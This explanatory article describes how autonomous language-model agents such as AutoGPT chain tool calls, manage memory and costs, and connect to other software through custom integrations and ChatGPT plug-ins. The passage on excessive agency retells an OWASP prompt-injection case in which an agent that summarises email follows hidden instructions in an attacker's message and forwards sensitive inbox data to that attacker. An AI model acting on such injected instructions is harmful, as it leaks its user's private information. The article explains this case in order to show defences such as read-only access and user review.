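# Autonomous AI agents with many tools: how AutoGPT and its successors connect to other software, and why each connection needs checking

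## What an autonomous language-model agent is

An autonomous agent, in the sense that became common after 2023, is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and calling software tools one after another, with little or no human input between steps. The tools may search the web, write files, send email or make payments. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, made the design widely known, and by late 2026 companies were selling such agents to millions of people. Most of what an agent can do depends on its connections to other software. For example, a model can make a bank transfer only after a developer has connected it to a bank's systems. An integration is the code, description, credentials and permissions that connect an agent to one application.

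### Booking a train with a chatbot and with an agent

A language model is a program trained on text to generate text. Given some words, it computes which words are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. A chatbot lets a person exchange messages with such a model. The model replies to each message, then does nothing until the person sends another.

Suppose a traveller in York asks a chatbot to find the cheapest train to London on Friday that arrives before noon, and to book a seat on it. A model without tools can draw only on its training and the text of the conversation, and neither contains Friday's fares. A good chatbot will tell the traveller this and explain where to look, while a worse one will give a plausible but wrong departure time and price. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists several weaknesses of this kind in the models of the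 time: no access to recent events, a tendency to invent facts, poor arithmetic, and no awareness of the passage of time. Either way, the traveller still has to open the railway's website, compare the trains and pay.

The traveller could paste the timetable into the chat and ask the model to compare the fares, but this works only if the text fits in the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The window also has to hold the request and the earlier conversation. The model keeps no other record of the exchange, so the chatbot program supplies the earlier messages again each time. A few dozen departures fit easily, but a national timetable probably does not, and text outside the window has no influence on the answer.

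The railway's website gets its departures from a server that other programs can also query through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another. A request for departures might contain two station codes and a date, and the reply would be a list of times and prices. A different request, with payment details, buys a ticket. To let a model make these requests, a developer turns each into a tool, a function the agent can call. The developer names the tool, for example "search trains" or "buy ticket", and describes in plain words what it does and what inputs it needs.

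An agent given the same request might have those two tools and a third that reads the traveller's calendar. The model first outputs a call to the search tool, with York, London and Friday as inputs. The program around the model recognises the call, sends the request to the railway's API and places the reply in the context window. The cheapest train leaves at seven. The model calls the calendar tool, finds an appointment in York until half past eight, chooses the cheapest train that leaves after it, and calls the tool that buys the ticket. If that train has just sold out, the tool returns an error, the error goes into the context window, and the model chooses another train. The traveller gets a message only at the end. The model produces only text, and ordinary code turns some of that text into requests, so the model never contacts the railway directly.

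An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, sees their results and chooses again until it meets the goal or something stops it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the code that builds each prompt (the text sent to the model), processes the answer, calls the tools and keeps track of the task's progress. The textbook also requires an agent to use feedback from its actions to adapt what it does next, as when the sold-out train leads to a different choice.

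Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues is narrower and more useful for the train example. It requires that the system's actions consistently contribute to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. An ordinary booking script also calls APIs in sequence, but a programmer fixed that sequence, whereas nobody told the agent to look at the calendar before paying. One agent can therefore handle requests that its developer never thought of, but the developer also can't tell from the harness's code which tools the agent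 will call on a given day, or in what order.

### Research prototypes and AutoGPT

Researchers had built the main parts before AutoGPT appeared. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and actions. The model wrote down what it needed to find out, called a simple Wikipedia API, read the result, and reasoned again. Compared with reasoning alone, this raised accuracy on a fact-checking test from 56.3% to 60.9%, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% on questions that required combining several articles. In a sample of wrong answers to the second test, which the team checked by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookups and none of the failures with them. However, nearly a quarter of the ReAct failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and in others the model kept repeating the same thought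 and action.

ReAct relied on a few worked examples in the prompt. In February 2023 Schick and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead trained a model to call tools. They had the model insert possible API calls into a large body of ordinary text, executed the calls, and kept only those whose results made the words that followed clearly easier to predict. Training the model on the remaining calls produced Toolformer, which could use a calculator, a calendar, a translation system, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, at completing factual statements. Toolformer was still some way from being an agent, because it could make at most one call per input, a limit meant to stop it from calling tools forever, and all five tools could only return information.

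AutoGPT had fewer restrictions. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. AutoGPT made its decisions using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. A user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals in ordinary language, and the program worked out the intermediate steps. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), it could search the internet, write text and code, and keep track of its sub-tasks in a database. Richards said he built it because chatbots, however powerful, could not refine their own prompts or automate a task from start to finish.

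AutoGPT went to the top of GitHub's trending list. By 21 April it had passed 100,000 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like, and had more than long-established software such as the programming language Go. *Agents on the Brain*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital, gives that figure and also says it was unclear how useful such agents were for real tasks. Stars are easy to give, so they show curiosity more than use. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware who tried AutoGPT and a simpler rival, BabyAGI, that April found no practical job that either did well. Others were more enthusiastic. Kahn described people using AutoGPT to research products and prepare podcasts, and using similar programs to write and debug software.

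The warnings from that month were mostly about ordinary accidents. Every step meant a paid request to OpenAI, so an agent left running could build up a large bill. An agent given careless instructions might also make a purchase or an appointment its user had not intended. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk, though he could also easily imagine such systems becoming hard to control.

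The public alarm came from a stunt in early April, when a user set up a copy of AutoGPT under the name ChaosGPT, told it to destroy humanity and attain immortality, and posted a video of the attempt. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, its only effect on the world by then was two tweets from an account with 19 followers, and it could do little more than search Google and tweet.

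### Autonomy, generality and access

ChaosGPT had a limitless goal and ran without supervision, yet it was nearly harmless. The reason is easier to see if we distinguish autonomy, generality and access, which descriptions of agents often conflate.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at the bottom of the scale can act only as its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates. An agent's autonomy depends partly on its settings. The train agent could stop and ask before every tool call, only before payments, or never. ChaosGPT's creator chose AutoGPT's "continuous" mode, in which the program keeps going until it marks the task as done.

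Generality is the range of tasks a system can take on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as separate from autonomy because a system can have much of one and little of the other. A driverless taxi makes thousands of decisions on a journey without human help, but it can only drive. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject, yet it does nothing between messages. Language models made agents general almost by default, since a user can state any goal in words and the model will produce some plan for it, though the plan may be poor, as the Tom's Hardware reviewer found.

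Access means which accounts, files, machines and money the tools can reach, and whether the agent can only read them or also change them. It depends far more on the integrations than on the model. For example, the original BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, did not carry out the steps the model generated, so its plans remained text. Other developers soon kept the basic idea and added access, building versions that acted on the internet.

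How much harm the same mistake can do depends largely on what the agent has access to. Suppose the train agent misreads "Friday" and works with the wrong date. If it can only search timetables, the traveller sees a useless list and asks again. If it can also use a payment card, it buys her a ticket for the wrong day, perhaps a non-refundable one. If it can also send email from her account, it may already have told her colleagues to expect her on that day.

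OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers agents that can do more than they should in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. The entry traces the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and notes that the range of possible damage depends on which systems the application can interact with. The first two causes concern access. A tool may include functions the task doesn't need, or it may log in to another system with more rights than the task needs.

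OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen an extension that can also send them. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. (Text from an outside source that a model wrongly follows as an instruction is known as prompt injection.) The developer could have reduced the agent's access by choosing an extension that can't send mail, or by logging in to the mail service with read-only rights. Requiring the user to review each message and press "send" would have reduced its autonomy. These measures limit the harm when the model is tricked, but they don't make it better at recognising tricks.

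The harm an agent can do depends on more than its access. A read-only agent can still mislead a person who then acts on its answer, and any given level of access leads to greater harm when nobody reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. Access can also be hard to measure, because a single tool that runs any command on a computer may reach every file and program available to the agent's account. OWASP therefore advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where they can and to build narrower ones, such as a tool that only writes files.

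Concern about excessive agency has grown as agents have spread. It ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models and third in the 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of security incidents, but the magazine attributes the rise in excessive agency's ranking to practitioners' judgement. The rise is therefore better evidence of what worries practitioners than of how often agents cause damage.

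By late 2026 agents have moved well beyond the hobbyist projects of 2023, such as an agent that could search Google and tweet. Companies sell them to consumers as personal assistants, and van Duijn and colleagues wrote their textbook for a graduate course on how to build and study them. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes AI systems as increasingly autonomous, connected to one another and built into businesses' everyday work.

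## How an agent turns a goal into a chain of tool calls

The April 2023 version of AutoGPT is a clear example of how a harness takes a model from a goal to a finished task, because its source code is public, it exchanged everything with the model as readable text, and early users published logs of their runs. Its developers called its tools "commands".

### What AutoGPT sent to the model

*AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces a complete prompt from 18 April. The prompt opens with a role, "Entrepreneur-GPT", an AI that develops and runs businesses, and then lists three goals, which are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and manage several businesses autonomously. The role and goals differed from user to user, but the rest of the opening text stayed the same.

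Four constraints come next. The model has a short-term memory of about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files immediately. If it can't remember how it did something, thinking about similar events will help. The user will not help it, and it may use only the listed commands.

The list has 19 commands, each with a name and the arguments (inputs) it takes. The entry for web search, for example, consists of the label "Google Search", the name "google" and a slot for the search text. Other commands read, write or delete files, open a web page and answer a question about it, run a Python program, run a command on the user's computer, generate an image, or start a helper agent. The list also includes "do nothing" and "task complete", which shuts the program down, but it has no command for asking the user a question.

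After some advice about working efficiently, the prompt requires the model to reply in JSON, a text format that arranges data in labelled fields. One part of the reply, "thoughts", has fields for the thought itself, the reasoning behind it, a plan, self-criticism and a short summary for the user. The other, "command", contains the name of one command and its arguments.

AutoGPT executed only the command in each reply, but it kept the whole reply and included it in later prompts when there was room, so a plan written at one step could guide the next. Yao and colleagues had used the same idea in ReAct, and AutoGPT added separate fields for planning and criticism.

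The harness then added the parts that changed with each call. The source file *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py* shows their order: the date and time, entries retrieved from the agent's long-term memory, recent messages, and a request to choose the next command.

### From reply to action

In outline, the program worked like this. (Models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 1,000 tokens come to about 750 English words.)

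```
history = empty list
memory  = empty store

repeat:
    related = the 10 entries in memory most similar to the last 9 messages
    prompt  = role, goals, constraints, commands, reply format
            + date and time
            + related, minus entries that push the prompt past 2,500 tokens
            + the newest messages in history, as many as fit
            + a request to choose the next command
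    reply   = language_model(prompt)
    command, arguments = parse(reply)
    if command is "task_complete": stop
    result  = run(command, arguments)     # error messages count as results
    add reply and result to history
    add reply and result to memory
```

Parsing means extracting the command from the model's text, which in 2023 often needed repair. A missing bracket or a stray line break makes JSON unreadable to ordinary code. AutoGPT's harness first tried to correct such errors itself and, if that failed, had a language model rewrite the text. It also translated a few command names that models tended to invent, such as "search" instead of "google" and "write_file" instead of "write_to_file".

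The harness then looked up the command's name and, in its default mode, waited for the user's approval before running the matching function. If the function failed or the command didn't exist, the error message went into the history like any other result, so the model could try something else. The harness never checked whether the agent had met its goals. A run ended when the model output "task complete", the user stopped it, or it reached a limit on the number of steps.

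### A run that found the weather and then got stuck

A user named _scott published several AutoGPT runs from April 2023 in *_scott's workspace* on Weights & Biases, a service for recording experiments. In one run, the agent is "Weather-Master", an expert forecaster with four goals: find the current weather in Dublin, find it in San Francisco, calculate the difference, and shut down.

In its first reply, the model wrote a sensible plan with the same four parts and chose the command "google", with "current weather in Dublin" as the argument. The harness ran the search and added eight results to the history, including a packing list for tourists. The model then chose "browse_website", with the address of AccuWeather's Dublin page and a question to answer from it. The command returned a short answer of mostly cloudy and 12°C. The model repeated both steps for San Francisco in two more turns and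 got 9°C. Each time the model rewrote the plan, it dropped the parts it had finished, so the plan got shorter.

Only the subtraction remained. On the fifth turn the model wrote four lines of Python that subtracted 9 from 12, and passed them to a command called "evaluate_code". Despite its name, this command sends the code to a language model for suggested improvements and doesn't run it. The suggestions were to use more descriptive variable names and add comments.

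The model lengthened the variable names as advised, submitted the code again and got nearly the same two suggestions. It then added comments, but put raw line breaks into the JSON, so the harness couldn't read the reply and returned an error. The model fixed the line breaks and got more advice about comments and variable names. The user then wrote that the code looked fine and the agent should run it. The model replied that it would run the code, but chose "evaluate_code" again. The user repeated the instruction, with the same result. The log ends with the eighth attempt in a row.

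At any point, the model could have saved the code to a file and called "execute_python_file", which does run code. It could also have done the simple sum itself (the answer is 3) and shut down. But the prompt gave only the name of "evaluate_code" and its one argument, without explaining what the command returned. The model still misunderstood the command after seeing results that should have corrected it.

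The field for self-criticism didn't help either. The prompt asked the model to criticise its own behaviour constantly, but it wrote "None" in all twelve replies of this run. Even when a model filled in the field, it could draw the wrong lesson. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) tested the program in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where one task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. In a logged example using GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper and weaker model, the agent's last move was to go to shelf 2, and nothing happened. A second model, which supplied suggestions, proposed going there again. The agent decided to re-examine the shelf and criticised itself for not being more thorough the first time.

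### Why the program forgot what it had done

AutoGPT had two kinds of memory. Short-term memory was the list of recent messages that the harness copied into each prompt. Long-term memory was a store outside the model, which the harness searched before each call.

The harness made the store searchable by converting each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looked for the ten entries closest to the last nine messages. This tends to find material about whatever the agent is already doing. An agent stuck on a subtraction gets back its earlier attempts at subtraction, while a result from a different part of the task may not be retrieved.

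According to Significant Gravitas' *Memory*, part of AutoGPT's documentation, the program wiped most versions of its "long-term" memory store each time it started. Users who chose the Redis database could keep its contents between runs by changing a setting.

The prompt had little room for either kind of memory. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, for example, the harness reserved 1,000 for the model's reply, which left 3,000. The fixed text, the date and the retrieved entries could take up to 2,500 of those, leaving as few as 500 for recent messages. The eight search results for Dublin were longer than that. The harness added messages from newest to oldest and stopped at the first one that didn't fit, so one long result could exclude every earlier message. If the newest message was too long, the model got no recent history.

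The program could therefore repeat work it had already finished. Once the record of a step had dropped out of the recent messages, the model could learn of it only if the memory search retrieved it or the agent had saved it to a file and later read that file. The list of goals stayed in every prompt, and nothing marked a goal as done. A model given the goal "find the weather in Dublin" and no record of a result will reasonably start searching.

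Another of _scott's runs looks like a case of this. The agent's task was to write code that searches for flights on Skyscanner. It wrote a script, saved it and read it back. On the next turn it repeated, word for word, the thoughts and search query from its first reply. Lost history is the likely explanation, but it is unproven because the log doesn't show exactly which messages the model received at that point.

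Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, blamed the loops on the limited context window. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, which cites users whose agents had looped all night, Xiao (2023) instead blamed the small set of commands and GPT-4's weakness at dividing a problem into steps that those commands could perform. The weather run supports Xiao's explanation. The model's replies refer to "improved code" and "my previous mistake", so it could evidently see its recent attempts and repeated them anyway. A larger window would probably have helped with the flight search but not with the subtraction.

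Xiao also thought that the specialised databases AutoGPT used for long-term memory were excessive. A run rarely produced more than a few thousand entries, and a computer can compare a query with 10,000 of them in under a second, whereas each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. The developers later removed support for four such databases, though they said this was because changes to the memory system had made them incompatible.

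One user's remedy, described in the project's discussion of *Auto-GPT v0.4.3*, was to keep the plan in a separate document and tell the agent to check it frequently. The same user noticed that the agent didn't follow the same steps each time, even with an identical plan, an empty memory and an empty folder. In versions from later in 2023, the harness had the model write a running summary of its past actions and included it in every prompt, as *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes. Before the first action, the summary was "I was created".

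### What a run cost

Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's introductory page, warned that the program was "quite expensive to run" and advised users to set spending limits. GPT-4 with a window of 8,000 tokens cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Xiao assumed that each step filled the window, with 6,400 tokens of input and 1,600 of output:

- input: 6.4 × $0.03 = $0.192
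- output: 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.096
- one step: $0.288
- 50 steps, which Xiao gives as typical for a small task: $14.40

This is close to the maximum cost of 50 such steps. The first few prompts of a run are shorter, and the replies in the weather log are a few hundred tokens at most. With 300 tokens of output per step, the total falls to $10.50. That is still a lot for Xiao's example, a Christmas recipe. A user who then wanted a Thanksgiving recipe had to pay the full amount again, because AutoGPT couldn't save a successful chain of steps and reuse it with one word changed.

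Input accounts for most of the bill because the harness resends the history with every call. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens to the history. The input is *P* at the first step, *P* + *a* at the second, *P* + 2*a* at the third, and so on. Over *n* steps the total is

*nP* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

For long runs the *n*² term dominates, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the cost. With a fixed prompt of 1,000 tokens, roughly the size of AutoGPT's, and 500 new tokens per step, 50 steps need 662,500 input tokens, or about $20 at 2023 prices. With 100 steps, the total rises to 2,575,000 tokens, or about $77.

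AutoGPT never reached that total because it limited how much history it sent to the model. In this example, the full history no longer fits into 6,400 tokens at the twelfth step, and from then on the harness drops old messages as it adds new ones. The input per step levels off, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Later models have far larger context windows, which let an agent keep much more of its history but also let the total input grow quadratically.

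Harnesses now reduce that cost in two main ways. With prompt caching, the model's provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt starts with the same text. With summarising, the harness replaces older messages with a short summary. The table continues the example, assuming that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that the model writes a 500-token summary after every ten steps. The figures are full-price input tokens, including those the model reads to write its summaries.

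| Steps | Whole history resent | With caching | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32,500 | 8,200 | 32,500 |
| 50 | 662,500 | 89,200 | 208,000 |
| 100 | 2,575,000 | 303,000 | 428,000 |

Caching makes the growing history cheaper to process but no shorter, so the cost still rises with the square of the number of steps and the context window still fills up. Caching also covers only the part of the prompt that is unchanged from the beginning. AutoGPT put the current time and the retrieved memories, which both changed with each call, before the recent messages, so caching would have covered little more than the fixed instructions. Summarising keeps the prompt short but loses detail. If the summary includes the fact that the agent checked the weather in Dublin but not the temperature of 12°C, the agent has to check again.

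### What agents do differently in 2025 and 2026

The basic loop is still in use. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, describes five steps: send the model a request with the available tools, receive a tool call, run the code, send back the output, and receive either a final answer or more calls. Anthropic describes the same exchange as a loop that continues as long as the model's reply ends in a request to use a tool. The differences are in how the model expresses a call, how many calls it can make at once, and how much of the work passes through the context window.

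AutoGPT gave its model written instructions to reply in JSON, and the model sometimes got the format wrong. Developers now train models specifically to call tools, and the call arrives separately from the rest of the reply. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an earlier method in which Claude, the company's model, wrote its calls between special tags and then stopped, much as AutoGPT's model wrote its commands in JSON. AutoGPT began moving to the newer method in mid-2023, when version 0.4.3 prepared it for OpenAI's function calling, according to Significant Gravitas' *Releases*.

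The format of the arguments has also become stricter. A developer now supplies a schema for each tool that lists the tool's inputs and their types. A train search might require two station codes as text and the number of passengers as a whole number. Since 2024, OpenAI has offered a strict setting that ensures a model's arguments follow the schema. This would have prevented the unreadable reply in the weather run. The setting doesn't check whether the values are correct, so if a model misreads "Friday", the wrong date still fits the schema.

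A schema wouldn't have stopped the model from misusing "evaluate_code" either, because all eight attempts supplied the right type of input. A better description might have, and it needed only one sentence explaining that the command reviews code without running it. Anthropic's *Define tools* includes guidance on writing effective descriptions alongside its instructions for schemas.

AutoGPT accepted one command per reply, but a current model can request several at once, as described in Anthropic's documentation. The searches for Dublin and San Francisco don't depend on each other, so an agent could run both at once, then open both web pages at once, and reach the subtraction after two calls to the model instead of four. Some tools, such as web search, can also run on the provider's servers, and the developer's program then usually just receives the results.

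A larger change is to let the model write a program that calls the tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains how Claude does this in a separate environment for running code. Suppose an agent must find which of 20 employees have exceeded their travel budgets. If it looks up each employee with an ordinary call, thousands of expense items pass through the context window. A script can instead make all 20 lookups, add up the figures and return only the names of those over the limit. Anthropic reports that on two tests of web research, adding this method to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and reduced input tokens by 24%. The company also uses it in Claude for Excel to edit spreadsheets with thousands of rows.

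The drawback is that the model sees only the intermediate results that the script returns. If one employee's expenses are in a different currency and the script doesn't allow for that, the model may get a neat list with a wrong name on it. But an agent can save a script and rerun it with different inputs, which partly answers Xiao's complaint about the second recipe.

Tool definitions take up space as well. AutoGPT could fit all 19 commands into every prompt, but an agent with hundreds of tools would use up much of its context window before starting work. OpenAI therefore lets models from GPT-5.4 onwards search for rarely used tools and load them only when needed. Anthropic has a similar feature that gives Claude access to thousands of tools.

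Developers now treat choosing what goes into the context window as a skill in its own right. Willison (2025) recommends calling this "context engineering", a term Karpathy had also endorsed. Summarising has become a standard component. Microsoft, for example, has published an interface for programs that shorten a chat's history, including by having a language model summarise it.

Helper agents are another way to save space. AutoGPT's "start_agent" command opened a separate conversation with GPT-3.5 and returned its answer. The helper had no commands of its own, so it could only write text. In current systems, a helper often has tools and a full context window. It might read 40 web pages and return one paragraph, adding only that paragraph to the main agent's history. Dividing the work also reduces the total number of tokens read, because that total rises with the square of a run's length.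 In the example above, five helpers taking ten steps each would read 162,500 tokens, compared with 662,500 for one agent taking fifty. This works best when the parts of the task are independent, since the main agent and its helpers share only the instructions it sends and the reports they return.

Agents still get stuck in loops. In *AI Agent Stuck in Infinite Loop*, a bug report from 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor asked its agent to run a test, and the agent ran it repeatedly until the user clicked "Skip". The user suspected that the agent was losing track of its previous actions. We can't tell from one report how common the problem is, but AutoGPT's users described the same symptom two years earlier.

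Agents can now work usefully for much longer than AutoGPT did. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that agents set up by Karpathy had run 700 experiments in two days. That month Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, released pi-autoresearch, an extension he made with David Cortés for a coding agent named Pi. According to Willison (2026), the extension records the state of the work in a file. AutoGPT's 2023 prompt also instructed the model to save important information to files, but saving depended on the model following that instruction.

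## Custom integrations and plug-ins that read an API's description

An agent's loop works the same way however many tools it has, but someone has to connect each tool to the application behind it. In a custom integration, a developer writes code for one application and one agent program. With a plug-in, the application's owner publishes a machine-readable description of its API, the harness copies the description into the prompt, and the model writes the requests. The agent needs no new code, which saves a lot of work but also means it can start using an application that nobody on the agent's side has studied.

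### What a developer writes for a custom integration

In April 2023, AutoGPT's commands were Python functions that its developers had built into the program. A user who wanted the agent to work with another service had to write a new function or wait for someone else to write it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates AutoGPT's template for add-ons to 11 April, twelve days after the program appeared. AutoGPT called these add-ons plug-ins, but they were custom integrations, each a package of Python code. According to SourcePulse's *Auto-GPT-Plugins by Significant-Gravitas*, some came from AutoGPT's own developers and others from the community, and users switched them on in a configuration file. The packages ran as part of AutoGPT, so anyone who installed one was trusting its author with whatever the agent could access.

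The present AutoGPT Platform uses "blocks" instead. A block has defined inputs and outputs and performs one operation, and users connect blocks to build an agent. AutoGPT's *Build your own Blocks* teaches developers the method with a block that fetches the summary of a Wikipedia article. In outline, the core of the block is three lines:

```
address = Wikipedia's summary address + topic
reply   = get(address)
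output("summary", reply["extract"])
```

Most of the guide is about everything else that a working integration needs.

Connecting to a service usually starts with sign-in, although some services, such as Wikipedia, can be read without it. Some services issue an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Others use OAuth, in which the user signs in on the service's own page and the service gives the program a token that permits certain actions, called scopes. To add a service that uses API keys, an AutoGPT developer registers the service's name, defines the credential, writes the block, describes the service for the settings page and adds an icon. OAuth also requires code for the sign-in procedure, plus an ID and a secret that identify AutoGPT to the service. The developer chooses which scopes a block requires, and can use that choice to apply least privilege, the rule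 that a program gets only the access its task requires. The platform inserts the credential when the block runs, so the model doesn't have to handle it.

A block has to send its inputs in the form the service expects. If a user asks the Wikipedia block about AC/DC, the slash looks like a divider in the web address, so the developer has to encode it, a step the guide's sample code doesn't show. Some rules limit which inputs can be combined. In another of the guide's examples, a message can carry only one of the following: media, a link, a poll, a place or a quotation. The developer writes that rule into the block's input schema so that the block rejects a bad combination before the service does.

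Results can be too long for the context window. AutoGPT's "browse_website" command avoided this by returning only a short answer, as in the weather run. A current block that produces a video can return a short reference to the stored file.

The guide separates failures that a user can fix from those that need the platform's operators. A user can correct a wrong API key, or wait after exceeding a rate limit (the number of requests a service accepts in a given period), but a broken database connection needs the operators. The developer has to work out which failures the service can produce and write a clear message for those the user can fix.

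Blocks that fetch an address supplied by a user need a further check, because the user could enter the address of a machine inside the operator's private network and have the platform fetch data from it. AutoGPT provides a request function that refuses private addresses and, by default, doesn't follow redirects to other pages.

Finally, services change their APIs. Each block comes with a test, but the Wikipedia block's test never contacts Wikipedia. It supplies the topic "Artificial Intelligence", a stand-in function returns "summary content", and the test checks that the block outputs those words. This is fast and reliable, and it shows that the block's own logic works. But if Wikipedia renamed the "extract" field, the test would still pass and every real request would fail. The developer would find out from users or from a separate test against the real service.

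Each block covers one operation, so a single application may need many. AutoGPT's catalogue lists 13 data-processing blocks for Airtable, an online database, including separate blocks to create, read, update and delete records. Using separate blocks also lets a developer divide a process where it is useful to do so. For Slant3D, a 3D-printing service, one block gets a price by creating a free draft order, and another submits an approved draft for manufacture. Someone had to learn how Slant3D handles orders to separate these steps.

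### How ChatGPT plug-ins worked

OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, a week before AutoGPT appeared. Twelve organisations made the first plug-ins, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* lists only two steps for a developer: build an API (or choose an existing one) and write two files that describe it.

The manifest was a short file with the plug-in's name, separate descriptions for people and for the model, the sign-in method and the location of the OpenAPI description. It was always at "/.well-known/ai-plugin.json" on the plug-in's website, so a program could find it. The OpenAPI description is a file in a standard format that lists a web API's addresses, inputs and outputs. OpenAPI was already widely used in 2023 because the same file can generate documentation for human programmers.

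At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plug-ins to enable, and ChatGPT placed their documentation in the model's context. Rickard noted in *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification* that a user could enable only three at once and that OpenAI limited the size of the OpenAPI description. Both limits make sense if the documentation has to share the context window with the conversation. Rickard also pointed out that plug-ins did not depend on a particular model, so in theory they should keep working when OpenAI changed the model.

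*I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023), published the day after the announcement, describes a working plug-in for Datasette, Willison's open-source program for publishing databases on the web. Datasette had an API that accepted queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the model could already write SQL. Willison had never used OpenAPI, so he asked ChatGPT to draft the API's description. His instructions to the model were a few sentences about the dialect of SQL that Datasette accepts. When he asked for the most popular add-ons to Datasette, the model wrote a query that sorted them by GitHub stars and returned the top five, then turned the result into a readable list.

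ChatGPT used plug-ins to answer one message at a time. An agent's harness can put the same two files in the model's prompt, and the model can then call the API at any step of the loop.

### One request from description to answer

Suppose a company called Station Bikes hires out bicycles at railway stations and wants agents to be able to check what is available. Both the company and its API are invented. Its manifest might read:

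```
{
  "name_for_human": "Station Bikes",
  "name_for_model": "station_bikes",
  "description_for_human": "Find a hire bike at your station.",
  "description_for_model": "Finds bicycles for hire at British
      railway stations. Cannot book them.",
  "auth": {"type": "none"},
  "api": {"type": "openapi", "url": "/openapi.yaml"}
}
```

The OpenAPI description, slightly shortened, covers a single operation:

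```
paths:
  /bikes:
    get:
      operationId: findBikes
      summary: List bicycles free to hire at a station on one day
      parameters:
        - name: station
          required: true
          description: Three-letter code, e.g. KGX for King's Cross
        - name: date
          required: true
          description: Day of hire, written YYYY-MM-DD
      responses:
        '200':
          description: Free bicycles, with prices in pence per day
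```

The harness puts both files in the prompt, along with today's date. The traveller from York, who now has a train to London, asks for the cheapest bicycle she can hire at King's Cross on Friday. The model matches the request to the "findBikes" operation and outputs its name with two arguments:

```
findBikes {"station": "KGX", "date": "2026-12-11"}
```

The harness looks up "findBikes" in the description, builds the web request and sends it to the company's server. The reply goes into the context window:

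```
{"bikes": [
  {"id": 57, "type": "electric", "price": 1800},
  {"id": 41, "type": "folding",  "price": 900}
]}
```

The model compares the prices and answers that the cheapest is a folding bicycle at £9 for the day. It adds that it can't make the booking. Nobody wrote code to turn "Friday" into a date, find the station's code or convert pence into pounds.

The example depends on small details of the description. If the company had left out the words "in pence", the model would have to guess whether 900 means £9 or £900. It would probably guess correctly for a bicycle, but a deposit of 5,000 would be harder to interpret. A developer writing a custom integration would probably notice the unit in the first test and add a line to convert it.

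In *How ChatGPT Plugins (could) work*, MarcoCardoso (2023) built a version of the mechanism from public information while working at Microsoft. The model wrote the complete web request, including the server's address, and ordinary code sent it. MarcoCardoso quickly noticed that the model could write a request to any server on the internet, although the description covered only one. An allowlist fixed this by letting requests go only to that API's domain, one at a time.

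The test API supplied to-do lists, and its published description contains a mistake. The server's address ends in "/todos" and the path adds "/todos" again, so a program that joined them as the OpenAPI standard requires would repeat it. The model left out the repetition and wrote an address that worked. In an earlier test with a wrong parameter name, however, the model gave the right answer only after MarcoCardoso explained the mistake in the chat. Unlike a repeated word, a wrong parameter name that sounds plausible doesn't look like an error, so the model has no reason to correct it.

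### Why OpenAI withdrew plug-ins and what replaced them

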